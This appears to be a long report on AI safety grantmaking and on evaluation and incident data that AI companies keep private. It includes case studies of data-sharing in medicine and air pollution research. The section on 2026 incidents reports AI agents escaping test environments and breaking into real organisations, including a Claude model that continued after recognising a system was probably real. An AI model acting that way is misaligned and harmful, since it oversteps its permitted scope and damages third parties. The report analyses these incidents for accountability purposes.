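Funders can now make decisions very quickly. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

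Active grantmaking suits risks that no existing team studies, because an open call on such a subject may attract no good applicants. Hazell found that few people had looked closely at many important areas, and that a week or so of shallow research could turn up promising projects. But the method depends on what a few grantmakers notice. The governance call had listed a database of AI incidents as an example of work it might fund. A team planning one could apply without knowing anyone at Coefficient Giving, but now has a less obvious way to seek funding.

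In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admits that it has had blind spots. It was slow to recognise that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that a smaller fund had already been making grants for that research.

### The S-process and regranting

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through its S-process, short for simulation process. The process is designed to combine the judgements of several evaluators without requiring them to agree.

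1. Each evaluator, called a recommender, studies the applications and estimates how much good each extra dollar would do for each project. The estimates usually fall as a project receives more money.
2. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates.
3. Tallinn makes similar estimates of the value of letting each recommender direct more money.
4. Software simulates the recommenders taking turns. In an earlier round, each simulated recommender gave $1,000 per turn to whichever project that person then valued most.
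5. Tallinn can make final adjustments before the fund announces the grants.

Suppose three recommenders each direct $100,000. All three value a popular project at 6 per dollar at first, and that value falls steadily to zero as the project's funding reaches $600,000. Only one of them sees any value in a neglected project, which she rates at 9 per dollar at first, falling steadily to zero at $180,000. The other two spend their combined $200,000 on the popular project, which lowers its value to 4 per dollar. She spends her whole $100,000 on the neglected project, because its value stays above the popular project's until her last dollar, when it also reaches 4.

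If the fund instead averaged the three sets of estimates, the neglected project would start at a value of 3 per dollar. The popular project would still be worth 3 per dollar after receiving the entire $300,000, so the neglected one would get nothing.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results show the same difference. The fund used twelve human recommenders and a simulated one whose estimates were the average of everyone's. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Three recommenders on one panel accounted for $1.56 million of that, and the simulated recommender accounted for none.

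A process that needs only one enthusiast helps neglected subjects, but one person's mistake can also get a weak project funded. The process also rewards large requests. If the applicants for the neglected project in the example persuaded their supporter that they could use $360,000, she would value the project's 100,000th dollar at 6.5 instead of 4. She would then have reason to give it more, even if the work had not changed.

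A full round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months. For faster decisions, the fund uses a form of regranting, in which a donor lets trusted individuals award money on their own judgement. It calls these awards Speculation Grants, and most recipients get the money within a month of approval. An applicant normally needs one to enter the main competition, so the people who approve these grants also largely decide who can compete. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses those people.

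Manifund, an online platform, also uses regranting and publishes every grant. In 2025 it made 234 grants worth about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000. A grant of that size is too small for a laboratory trial, but it could pay native speakers to check the replies in a multilingual safety test. A regrantor who knows the language and the researchers could approve such a grant in days.

### Pooled funds

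Donors can pool their money and let one organisation choose the projects. The largest recent example is the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, it has £27 million for some 60 projects, an average of about £450,000. Recipients can also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists. The project funds research on making AI systems act as intended, so it will probably produce more new methods than risk data.

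The AI Safety Fund is more relevant to missing data. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with several philanthropic donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, and it raised over $10 million. It requested proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum reports that reviewers chose the fund's latest 11 projects from more than 100 proposals. The projects include benchmarks, uplift studies and a study of how groups of AI agents might enforce rules among themselves.

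Pooling money in a fund spares small donors the cost of hiring their own experts. It also replaces several independent opinions with one, which is a disadvantage when the fund's reviewers don't know a subject well.

### Is grantmakers' time the bottleneck?

In May 2026 Muehlhauser argued that AI safety was short of people who could give money away well. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but very few advisers could find and vet projects for them. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving made one fewer hire, he wrote, that money would usually go out a year later.

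Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants, though he spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17–33 million. At Coefficient Giving, he saw proposals that probably deserved funding wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them.

The writer Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not convinced. He thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each make good use of another $10 million. The fund hires evaluators for a month or two, and they direct millions to groups like these because the groups seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving could do the same, or it is too hard to do well and the fund is doing harm and should stop.

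Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can be short of money for other reasons. It may want donors other than Coefficient Giving, or its extra plans may be useful but not as good as other grants. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for Coefficient Giving to investigate a renewal. He also expected the new staff on his team to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which take much longer per grant than assessing applications.

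Only the last of his reasons for a funding gap is clearly a shortage of staff. Changes at Coefficient Giving also support part of Alexander's argument. In spring 2026 it began a project to speed up its grants, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. That August, it committed more money than in all of 2025. Some of the earlier delay evidently came from procedure. However, a few very large grants may account for much of the rise, and it is too early to know whether the faster decisions were good.

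Muehlhauser's case is much stronger for neglected risks. A temporary evaluator can recommend more money for METR after reading its reports and talking to its staff, but nobody can evaluate a study of how mistakes spread through groups of agents if no team has proposed one. Good proposals can be scarce as well. Favaloro, a former technical safety grantmaker, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back Open Philanthropy's work in that area, but was also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. Paying for results takes less of a grantmaker's time, but only where the funder can specify the result.

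Coefficient Giving could help settle the question by publishing how many proposals its staff judged good enough to fund and how long each had to wait.

### Reserved shares for neglected risks

A funder could set aside part of its budget for neglected risks instead of making them compete with everything else. Suppose the weakest $1 million of winning projects in an open competition would do 10 units of good, and reviewers expect the best $1 million of projects on neglected risks to do 8. If the reviewers are right, moving $1 million to the neglected risks would lose 2 units. But if they underestimate those projects by more than 20%, the projects' true value is above 10 and moving the money does more good.

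Coefficient Giving's selection criteria are a reason to suspect such a bias. It looked at each governance applicant's record of managing similar projects and generally preferred researchers at established institutions. These are sensible ways to avoid wasting money, but people entering a neglected subject will often score badly on them. No one has measured the size of the effect in AI safety, so the 20% threshold can help funders think about the choice but can't settle it.

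The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round shows how a reserved share can fail. The fund added two small panels to its main one. The Fairness Track was meant to support ways of using AI to help disadvantaged people, and the Freedom Track to support work against concentrations of power.

| Panel | Expected | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
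| Fairness | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Simulated average of all recommenders | No estimate | $3.58 million |

The panels could recommend money for any application, and they often did so across tracks. The Freedom panel directed nearly $14 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million in total. Applications that named both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million, though applicants could tick both boxes without penalty. Although the fund had reserved places for people with particular interests, it had not set aside money for particular subjects.

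The fund set stricter rules for three additional rounds in 2026, one each on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each round has its own recommenders, an extra application form and an expected budget of $2–4 million, which only applications for that round can win. The fund chose these themes partly because earlier rounds may have overlooked them. It expected to announce the results by the end of November.

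A reserve for AI risk data could follow the same rules, with reviewers who know the neglected subject. The funder would also need to seek out applicants, because a competition limited to that subject might otherwise attract only a few weak proposals. A funder unsure whether its reviewers are biased against neglected subjects could start with 5% of its budget, ask outside experts to rescore some of the proposals that lost in the open competition, and enlarge the reserve if the experts scored those on neglected subjects much higher than its reviewers had.

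### Money from the companies under study

Several of these funds take money from AI companies, and more of the field's money may soon come from people who own shares in those companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe expects the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets (cited in Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If the owners gave away 10% of that each year, all causes together would receive $37 billion a year.

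TNW argues this would make independent scrutiny of AI depend on the value of AI companies. If their shares halved in value, giving at the same rate would fall to about $18.5 billion, perhaps just as the companies were cutting their own safety spending. A donor could reduce this risk by selling shares early and putting the money in a diversified fund.

Donors might also favour the company that made them rich. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He thinks philanthropy should build safeguards for AI because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves.

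The usual defence of industry-funded safety research is that donors don't choose the projects, but this defence is stronger for some programmes than for others. The Alignment Project has backing from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, but a government institute runs it and an expert advisory board leads it. The AI Safety Fund used to be managed by an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by four of the fund's donors, took over direct management.

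The S-process only partly separates the donor from the evaluators, because Tallinn decides how much influence each recommender has. In an earlier round, the fund's conflict-of-interest rules let a recommender with ties to an applicant answer questions, but not join the discussion or fund that applicant. Other recommenders could still make up the missing funding if they were keen on the project.

Evidence of actual bias is strongest in medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies did. This finding doesn't show how large the effect is in AI safety, where the studies, donors and publication rules are different.

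The AI examples are harder to interpret. The biology trial that the Frontier Model Forum helped pay for found no clear uplift, which is a convenient result for the Forum's members. But the trial included precautions against bias, so its funding is a weak reason to doubt the result. Redwood Research helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Redwood's money came from Coefficient Giving, including a $36.6 million grant in November 2025. Because the investigation wasn't about Coefficient Giving, it can't show whether a nonprofit would be equally frank about its own donor.

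Bias in the choice of subjects is harder to detect than bias in results. None of the AI Safety Fund's 11 latest projects is about dependence on chatbots, a subject that would be awkward for the companies. But Strauss and colleagues found no university papers on it either, so company money may not explain the gap.

Donors' preferences affect what gets funded. Coefficient Giving writes that Good Ventures sometimes declines outstanding projects, and mentions some conservative groups working on AI policy as a possible example. Coefficient Giving says it can typically offer other donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants Good Ventures makes. That figure comes from an appeal for new donors, so it may be optimistic. Hazell lists donors' firm objections to some projects as a drawback of the job, though they rarely troubled him.

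Many grantees want less than half of their money to come from Good Ventures. If a nonprofit limits Good Ventures to half of its budget, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. A team that tests AI models should not get the other half from the companies whose models it tests, though it may still need their cooperation. For example, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days working at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

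## Evaluation data that companies keep private

Grants can pay for new evidence, but AI companies already own some of the evidence that funders want, such as unpublished test results and records of how people use the companies' products. Companies often have good reasons to withhold some of this material, but seldom all of it.

### What companies withhold

Strauss and colleagues list several kinds of data that only the companies can see in full: logs of users' conversations, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and methods, and the results of internal evaluations. Outsiders also lack access to many test questions and to versions of models without safeguards.

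| Withheld item | What a forecaster could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Unpublished test results | How abilities changed between releases, and which tests went badly |
| Private test items | Whether a test measures the right ability and scores it correctly |
| Elicitation methods | How much of a higher score came from extra effort by the testers |
| User logs | How often harmful behaviour occurs, including rare kinds |
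| Incident reports | How often safeguards fail, and how serious the near misses were |
| Models without safeguards | What a criminal could do after stealing a model or defeating its safeguards |

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for example by training it further or giving it better tools. Coefficient Giving cites a study in which fine-tuning improved GPT-4's results by 26 percentage points. It also cites METR's tests of OpenAI's o1-preview, which did much better after METR changed the software around the model. If a company reports 40% for its old model and 60% for its new one, forecasters who don't know how much effort it put into elicitation each time can't tell how much of the gain came from the model.

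User logs matter most for rare harms, which a panel of volunteers is too small to measure. Companies sometimes publish summaries of their logs, but these can leave out important users. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing individuals, covered people using Anthropic's own app but not businesses that build products on its models.

### Which reasons cover which data

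Companies can give five main reasons for secrecy, and each covers only some of the data.

| Item | Trade secrets | Liability | User privacy | Leakage into training | Help to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished test results | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Private test items | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Elicitation methods | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| User logs | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
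| Incident reports | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Models without safeguards | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |

Rivals could copy a good elicitation method as soon as they read about it. They could also use scores for an unreleased model to judge how far ahead or behind its developer is. The argument for secrecy weakens once the model is on sale, because rivals can then test it themselves, and it hardly applies to a retired model.

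Concerns about liability apply mainly to logs and incident reports. A lawyer could use an internal report to prove that a company knew about a danger and did nothing. The risk of being sued is real. Strauss and colleagues mention lawsuits against the chatbot company Character.ai over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. But fear of lawsuits explains secrecy better than it justifies it, since forecasters often need the same records that would embarrass a company in court.

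People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, and removing names may not hide who they are. Privacy is a strong reason to withhold these conversations but a weak reason to withhold totals. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, including how much people use a model and in which countries. Neither figure has to reveal anything about an individual, yet usage data were among the subjects on which the companies disclosed least.

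Leakage is a good reason to keep test questions private, but not to withhold the scores. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders can't check whether secrecy has prevented leakage. The need for secrecy declines as a test ages. Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, but its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still listed only two of the 43 problems as public in mid-November. Epoch AI may want the others for testing weaker models.

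The main reason to guard models without safeguards is that anyone who obtained one could get advice on hacking or weapons without a refusal. Some elicitation methods and unfixed software flaws could also help attackers, but a flaw no longer carries this risk once the victim has repaired it.

After a model's release, none of the five reasons gives a company much cause to hide that it tested the model for a particular risk. A list of tests without results would reveal few secrets but be very useful to funders.

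### How secrecy misleads funders

Suppose companies have studied six out of ten risks and published results on three of those six. Seven risks would look unstudied, although companies had results on three of them. A funder who picked one of the seven at random would have a 43% chance of paying for work that a company had already done. The repeated work would still have some value, because people may trust an independent result more than a company's own. But the funder might have preferred a risk that nobody had studied, and could probably have repeated the company's experiment more cheaply if the method had been public.

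Published results can also be a biased sample of all results. The best-known measurement of this bias comes from medicine, where in 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the results published in journals.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published with a result matching the FDA's judgement | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
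|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Doctors who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive. The drugs' average effect looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

Unpublished trials were only part of the problem. If the journals had presented the 11 misleading trials as the FDA judged them, 73% of the published trials would still have been positive. If every trial had been published but those 11 were still presented favourably, 66% would have been positive. Publishing more results would therefore have helped, but readers also needed to know what each trial had originally set out to measure.

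Nobody can make the same calculation for AI, because no regulator is known to hold a complete file of companies' tests. Even the direction of any bias is uncertain. Companies want high scores on useful skills and usually want low scores on dangerous ones, but a high score on a dangerous skill can also make a model look powerful. OpenAI published its agents' low success rates on research tasks, which is hard to explain as boasting. Anthropic told the public that its research speed-up was below the threshold of 2, but didn't say how close one indicator came to it. This one example doesn't show how common such omissions are.

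### Choosing the best of many private scores

Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, provides much better evidence of selection. Its users compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model converts the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million comparisons involving 243 models. It found that between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta privately tested 27 variants, while Google tested 10. Meta also tested 16 variants on a separate leaderboard for images, bringing its total to 43. The leaderboard publishes scores only for models available to the public, so the results for the other variants stayed private.

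A company that tests many variants can get an inflated score even if they are all equally good. Chance makes some scores too high and others too low, and the company can release the variant with the highest one. If σ is the standard error of a single score, the expected best of N scores is roughly:

true score + c × σ

The multiplier c depends on N. It is about 1.5 for 10 variants and 2.0 for 27.

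Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point difference. Those margins imply a standard error of about 11 points, which would make the best-scoring of 27 identical models look about 21 points better than it was. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

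The paper's simulations are less reliable. The simulated gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new users voted on the released model.

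Arena is right that new votes remove errors due to chance, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing, from several variants that really differ, the one Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. That is reasonable for a company choosing a product, but forecasters want to know how much of the score reflects general ability rather than a good fit with one group of voters. The unpublished scores would help them find out. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply ignored this problem, and he argued that hiding the other scores encourages companies to game the leaderboard.

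The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an unstated policy and found no private tests by academic laboratories. Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. But it promised to state explicitly in a future version that developers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear. It also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

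Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. The count of 27 variants is the most secure finding, because Arena's reply did not dispute it. It shows that at least one major developer ran many more tests than the public could see, but not that companies select their safety results in the same way.

### Who owned FrontierMath

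Companies can also control a benchmark that outsiders believe to be independent. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath and owns them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, but would not receive the solutions to a reserved set of 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

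Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model that December. It did not explain who owned the problems until early 2025. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most had expected only Epoch AI to use their work. The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling them that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI has since promised to disclose sponsors and access to data from the start.

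These details affect how much weight to give o3's reported score of 25%. Coefficient Giving notes that OpenAI ran the test itself, had access to the benchmark and used much more computing power than earlier tests had. OpenAI agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it has done so. The reserved set gives some protection, but it has only 50 problems. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the difference between its scores on those 50 and on the 250 open ones would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a smaller advantage from having seen the solutions could easily go unnoticed.

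Private ownership may also have delayed the discovery of errors. The June 2026 revision corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. In November 2026, OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

OpenAI paid for a test that many forecasters have used, and Epoch AI had approached several other possible funders first. A philanthropic funder could have bought the same problems without giving a developer the solutions. Funders of future benchmarks can insist that no company owns a test that will be used on its own models, and that all contributors know who is paying.

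### Delays in reporting incidents in 2026

Incident data can be missing because a company hasn't looked for incidents or because it hasn't disclosed those it found. Several cases in 2026 make it possible to distinguish delays in looking from delays in disclosing.

In July, after OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 old test runs for similar problems. It found six runs in which its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) attributes the breaches to an internet connection that Irregular, the firm running the test environment, had left open by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and continued after identifying the system in its reasoning as probably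 real. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed the intrusions at the time, according to *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (O'Neill and Ghaffary).

Google's Gemini broke into three companies during tests that Irregular ran in May, and Irregular told Google in late July. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google confirmed the breaches only after questions from the Wall Street Journal. Google did so on Friday, 18 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

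OpenAI told the Australian government in September about an intrusion in June, which the company had learned of in August.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company learned of it | When it disclosed it | Time from incident to disclosure | Time from learning to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 8–10 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest | 6 days |
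| Google, three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | About four months | About seven weeks |
| OpenAI, Australia | June | August | September, to the government | Two to four months | Up to two months |

Most of Anthropic's delay came before it knew about the breaches. Faster publication would have saved only six days, while regular searches of test records could have saved months. Google also learned late, but then took about seven weeks to tell the public.

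Google said the breaches had caused no damage and that Gemini had stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers find and report security flaws. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bug bounties invite people to look for flaws, and these three had not. Forecasters can learn from even a harmless breach what a model can do and whether it stops. If Google's account is right, some of the evidence that went unreported was reassuring, since Gemini stopped and Opus 4.7 did not.

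Delays in disclosure make early counts of incidents too low. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* describes another intrusion in May, when OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role months later. A count of intrusions by AI models at the end of June would have missed at least six that companies later acknowledged: Anthropic's earliest, Google's three, RubyGems and the Australian case. A rise in reports from July onwards may therefore reflect companies' searches for past intrusions as well as more frequent attacks.

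Late and separate disclosures can also make related incidents look independent. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regards breaches by models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as one issue. A researcher who counted them as four separate failures would overestimate how often test environments fail for different reasons. However, each run is still useful evidence of how models behave once they get out.

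### What companies already publish

When companies release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities, risks and safeguards. These reports often cover biology, cybersecurity and automated AI research, and some include results from outside testers. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 also covers the model without its safeguards, a version most readers could not have tested themselves. Anthropic concluded that this version could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

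Disclosure can also hurt a company more than silence. Anthropic searched its records, found three breaches and drew headlines about hacking. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report. If the public and regulators treat every disclosure as proof of unusual carelessness, companies will have less reason to look for problems. Funders and researchers can reduce this penalty by asking which companies have searched their records, as well as how many incidents each has reported.

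In the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues found that leading models generally go through many evaluations and that companies tend to publish results on both abilities and risks. But the companies often say too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests.

| Group in the 2025 index | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
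| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM had the highest transparency score, 95, and xAI and Midjourney had the lowest, 14 each. Some companies can evidently be open despite trade secrets, although IBM has less to lose than a developer competing to have the most capable model. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, although one company declined to take part because it considered this kind of transparency unsuitable for such firms.

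The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this is poor evidence that companies became more secretive. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 measures unchanged, introduced 55 new ones and made some of the others stricter. They also scored a different group of companies. Only 7 of the 23 companies they contacted submitted a report, compared with 14 companies a year earlier, so the researchers searched public documents for information on the other six companies they scored, including Anthropic.

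A company can lose points for justified secrecy. To get credit for a repeatable risk test, it has to publish the test's code and prompts. Publishing these for a test of weapons knowledge could help attackers or let other developers train on the questions. The company could still publish the number of attempts, the spending limit, whether safeguards were on, and how much the test overlapped with its training data.

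## Ways of giving outsiders access to private data

A company that refuses to publish its data may still let selected outsiders examine them. What the outsiders can learn depends on who holds the data, who chooses the questions and who decides what to publish. Usually no law requires the company to give access, so it also needs a reason to agree. Three arrangements, in medicine, air pollution research and aviation, have been used long enough to have a track record, including failures.

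| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who chooses the question | Who decides on publication | What the owner gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YODA Project (clinical trials) | The company, on a secure platform | Outside researchers | The researchers, who must report their results | Trust in its products, and sometimes new collaborators |
| Health Effects Institute's reanalysis (air pollution) | Harvard University and the American Cancer Society | An expert panel | The institute | Independent confirmation of disputed results |
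| ASIAS (aviation) | MITRE, a nonprofit | A board from government and industry | Most results stay inside the programme | Lessons from other airlines' flights |

### Company trial data at Yale

Medtronic, a medical device company, sold a protein used in spine surgery to stimulate bone growth. Researchers reported no complications from it in 13 industry-sponsored trials with 780 patients. Aspenberg (2011), in *Under-reported complications related to BMP use in spine surgery*, contrasted this with government databases and unsponsored studies, which recorded several problems, including swelling that blocked patients' airways.

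In August 2011 Medtronic agreed to open its trial data to the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project. *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* describes how YODA chose two research groups, at Oregon Health & Science University and the University of York, and had each analyse the data with its own protocol. Both groups reported in 2013 that Medtronic's product relieved pain little better than a bone graft, if at all.

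Johnson & Johnson joined the YODA Project in 2014 and offered data from nearly all its drug trials except the earliest safety studies. Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018), in *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*, describe how the arrangement works. Several of them work for Johnson & Johnson or Medtronic.

1. A researcher submits a proposal, which YODA posts online if it grants access.
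2. YODA's reviewers judge the science without knowing who wrote the proposal or who is paying for the work.
3. The company, which also doesn't know the applicant's identity, checks whether the data exist and whether it can remove patients' identities.
4. The researcher's institution signs a one-year agreement that bans using the data for lawsuits or commercial purposes.
5. The researcher analyses the data on a secure platform that does not allow downloads.
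6. The researcher reports the results to YODA, which posts a summary even if no journal publishes them.

Johnson & Johnson pays for all of this, but YODA makes the final decision on each request. By August 2018, YODA had received 100 requests for the company's data and rejected none, although it sent 36 back for changes.

Some researchers who got access did not finish the work. Of 82 projects that had received data, 11 had produced a publication and 19 had stopped. Some researchers were too busy, and others lacked the statistical skill to work on the platform. The platform was also hard to learn, and it sometimes shut down and lost their work. Only four groups asked for Medtronic's data after the 2013 reviews, and two of them never finished. Medtronic withdrew the data in 2015, about a year and a half after the last request.

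YODA later moved to a better platform and began checking each year whether researchers were still using their access, according to Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025). By January 2025 it had approved 431 proposals, which had led to 157 publications. Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* (2026) reports that more than 500 trials are available.

YODA is independent, but companies choose which trials to offer through it. By August 2018, researchers had asked about 207 trials that were not on the public list, and 83 of them were unavailable. Most of these were still running or recently finished, fell outside the agreement, or involved products regulators had not yet approved. An AI company could likewise share records of its old models but withhold those of its newest models, which forecasters need most.

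Outsiders can also wait a long time for data or be refused it. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* reports that its team asked YODA for data from three studies in May 2020 and received it in October 2021. On Vivli, another sharing platform, Pfizer refused the team access to a trial because it saw too little scientific merit in their approach.

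*Heterogeneity and Utility of Pharmaceutical Company Sharing of Individual-Participant Data Packages* measured how often companies refuse requests for trial data. Its researchers requested data from 91 trials of cancer drugs and received 70 sets, after a median of 123 days. In 11 of the 21 refusals, the company itself judged the planned analysis repetitive or statistically unsound. Those judgements may have been correct, but the company had a stake in the decision, which YODA's reviewers do not.

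YODA also saved effort by preparing most data only after someone asked. Researchers had requested 68% of its listed trials by 2018, compared with about 15% on platforms that prepared everything in advance. An AI company could copy this by publishing a list of the records it holds and removing personal details only from those that researchers request.

### The carmakers' institute and the confidential cohorts

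Harvard's Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years and reported in 1993 that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found a difference of 17%. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used both studies to justify new limits on fine particles in 1997, some critics in Congress and industry demanded the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

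Harvard and the Society asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organise an independent reanalysis. HEI typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from companies that make or sell vehicles and engines, so it doesn't rely solely on the regulator or the industry. According to HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000), an expert panel chose the analysts by competition, a board of interested parties and scientists advised on which questions to ask, and a separate panel reviewed the results. The original researchers could publish their comments in the same volume.

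The analysts, led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa, first checked a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. They got 28% instead of 26% for the Six Cities study and 18% instead of 17% for the larger one. When they tried other statistical models, the link between fine particles and deaths remained, but it weakened in models that allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities or for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. The critics were therefore wrong about the basic result but partly right that it depended on the method.

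The work took from 1998 to 2000, too late to inform the 1997 decision, and it did not end the dispute. Harvard Magazine (2018) reports that Congress and the EPA continued to attack the Six Cities study as "secret science". In 2018 the EPA proposed to restrict its use of studies whose data were not public, and a federal court threw out the final rule in 2021. A trusted body can satisfy people who want to know whether a result is right, but it has less effect on people who object to the result's consequences.

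AI has no institute with this mix of public and industry funding. Such a body could examine a disputed company claim, such as that a model falls below a danger threshold, without making the evidence public. It would have to work much faster than HEI did, because companies would replace their models before a two-year reanalysis was finished.

### Airlines' pooled flight records

US airlines collect two kinds of safety data that could end careers. One is the digital record of routine flights, which can show, for instance, how often pilots approach a runway too fast. The other is reports in which pilots and other staff admit their own mistakes. According to Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, it took about ten years of talks and rule-making with airlines and pilot unions to develop legal protections.

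The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally does not use these data to punish people unless they broke the law on purpose. FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2003) also protects the staff reports from public disclosure, including under the Freedom of Information Act.

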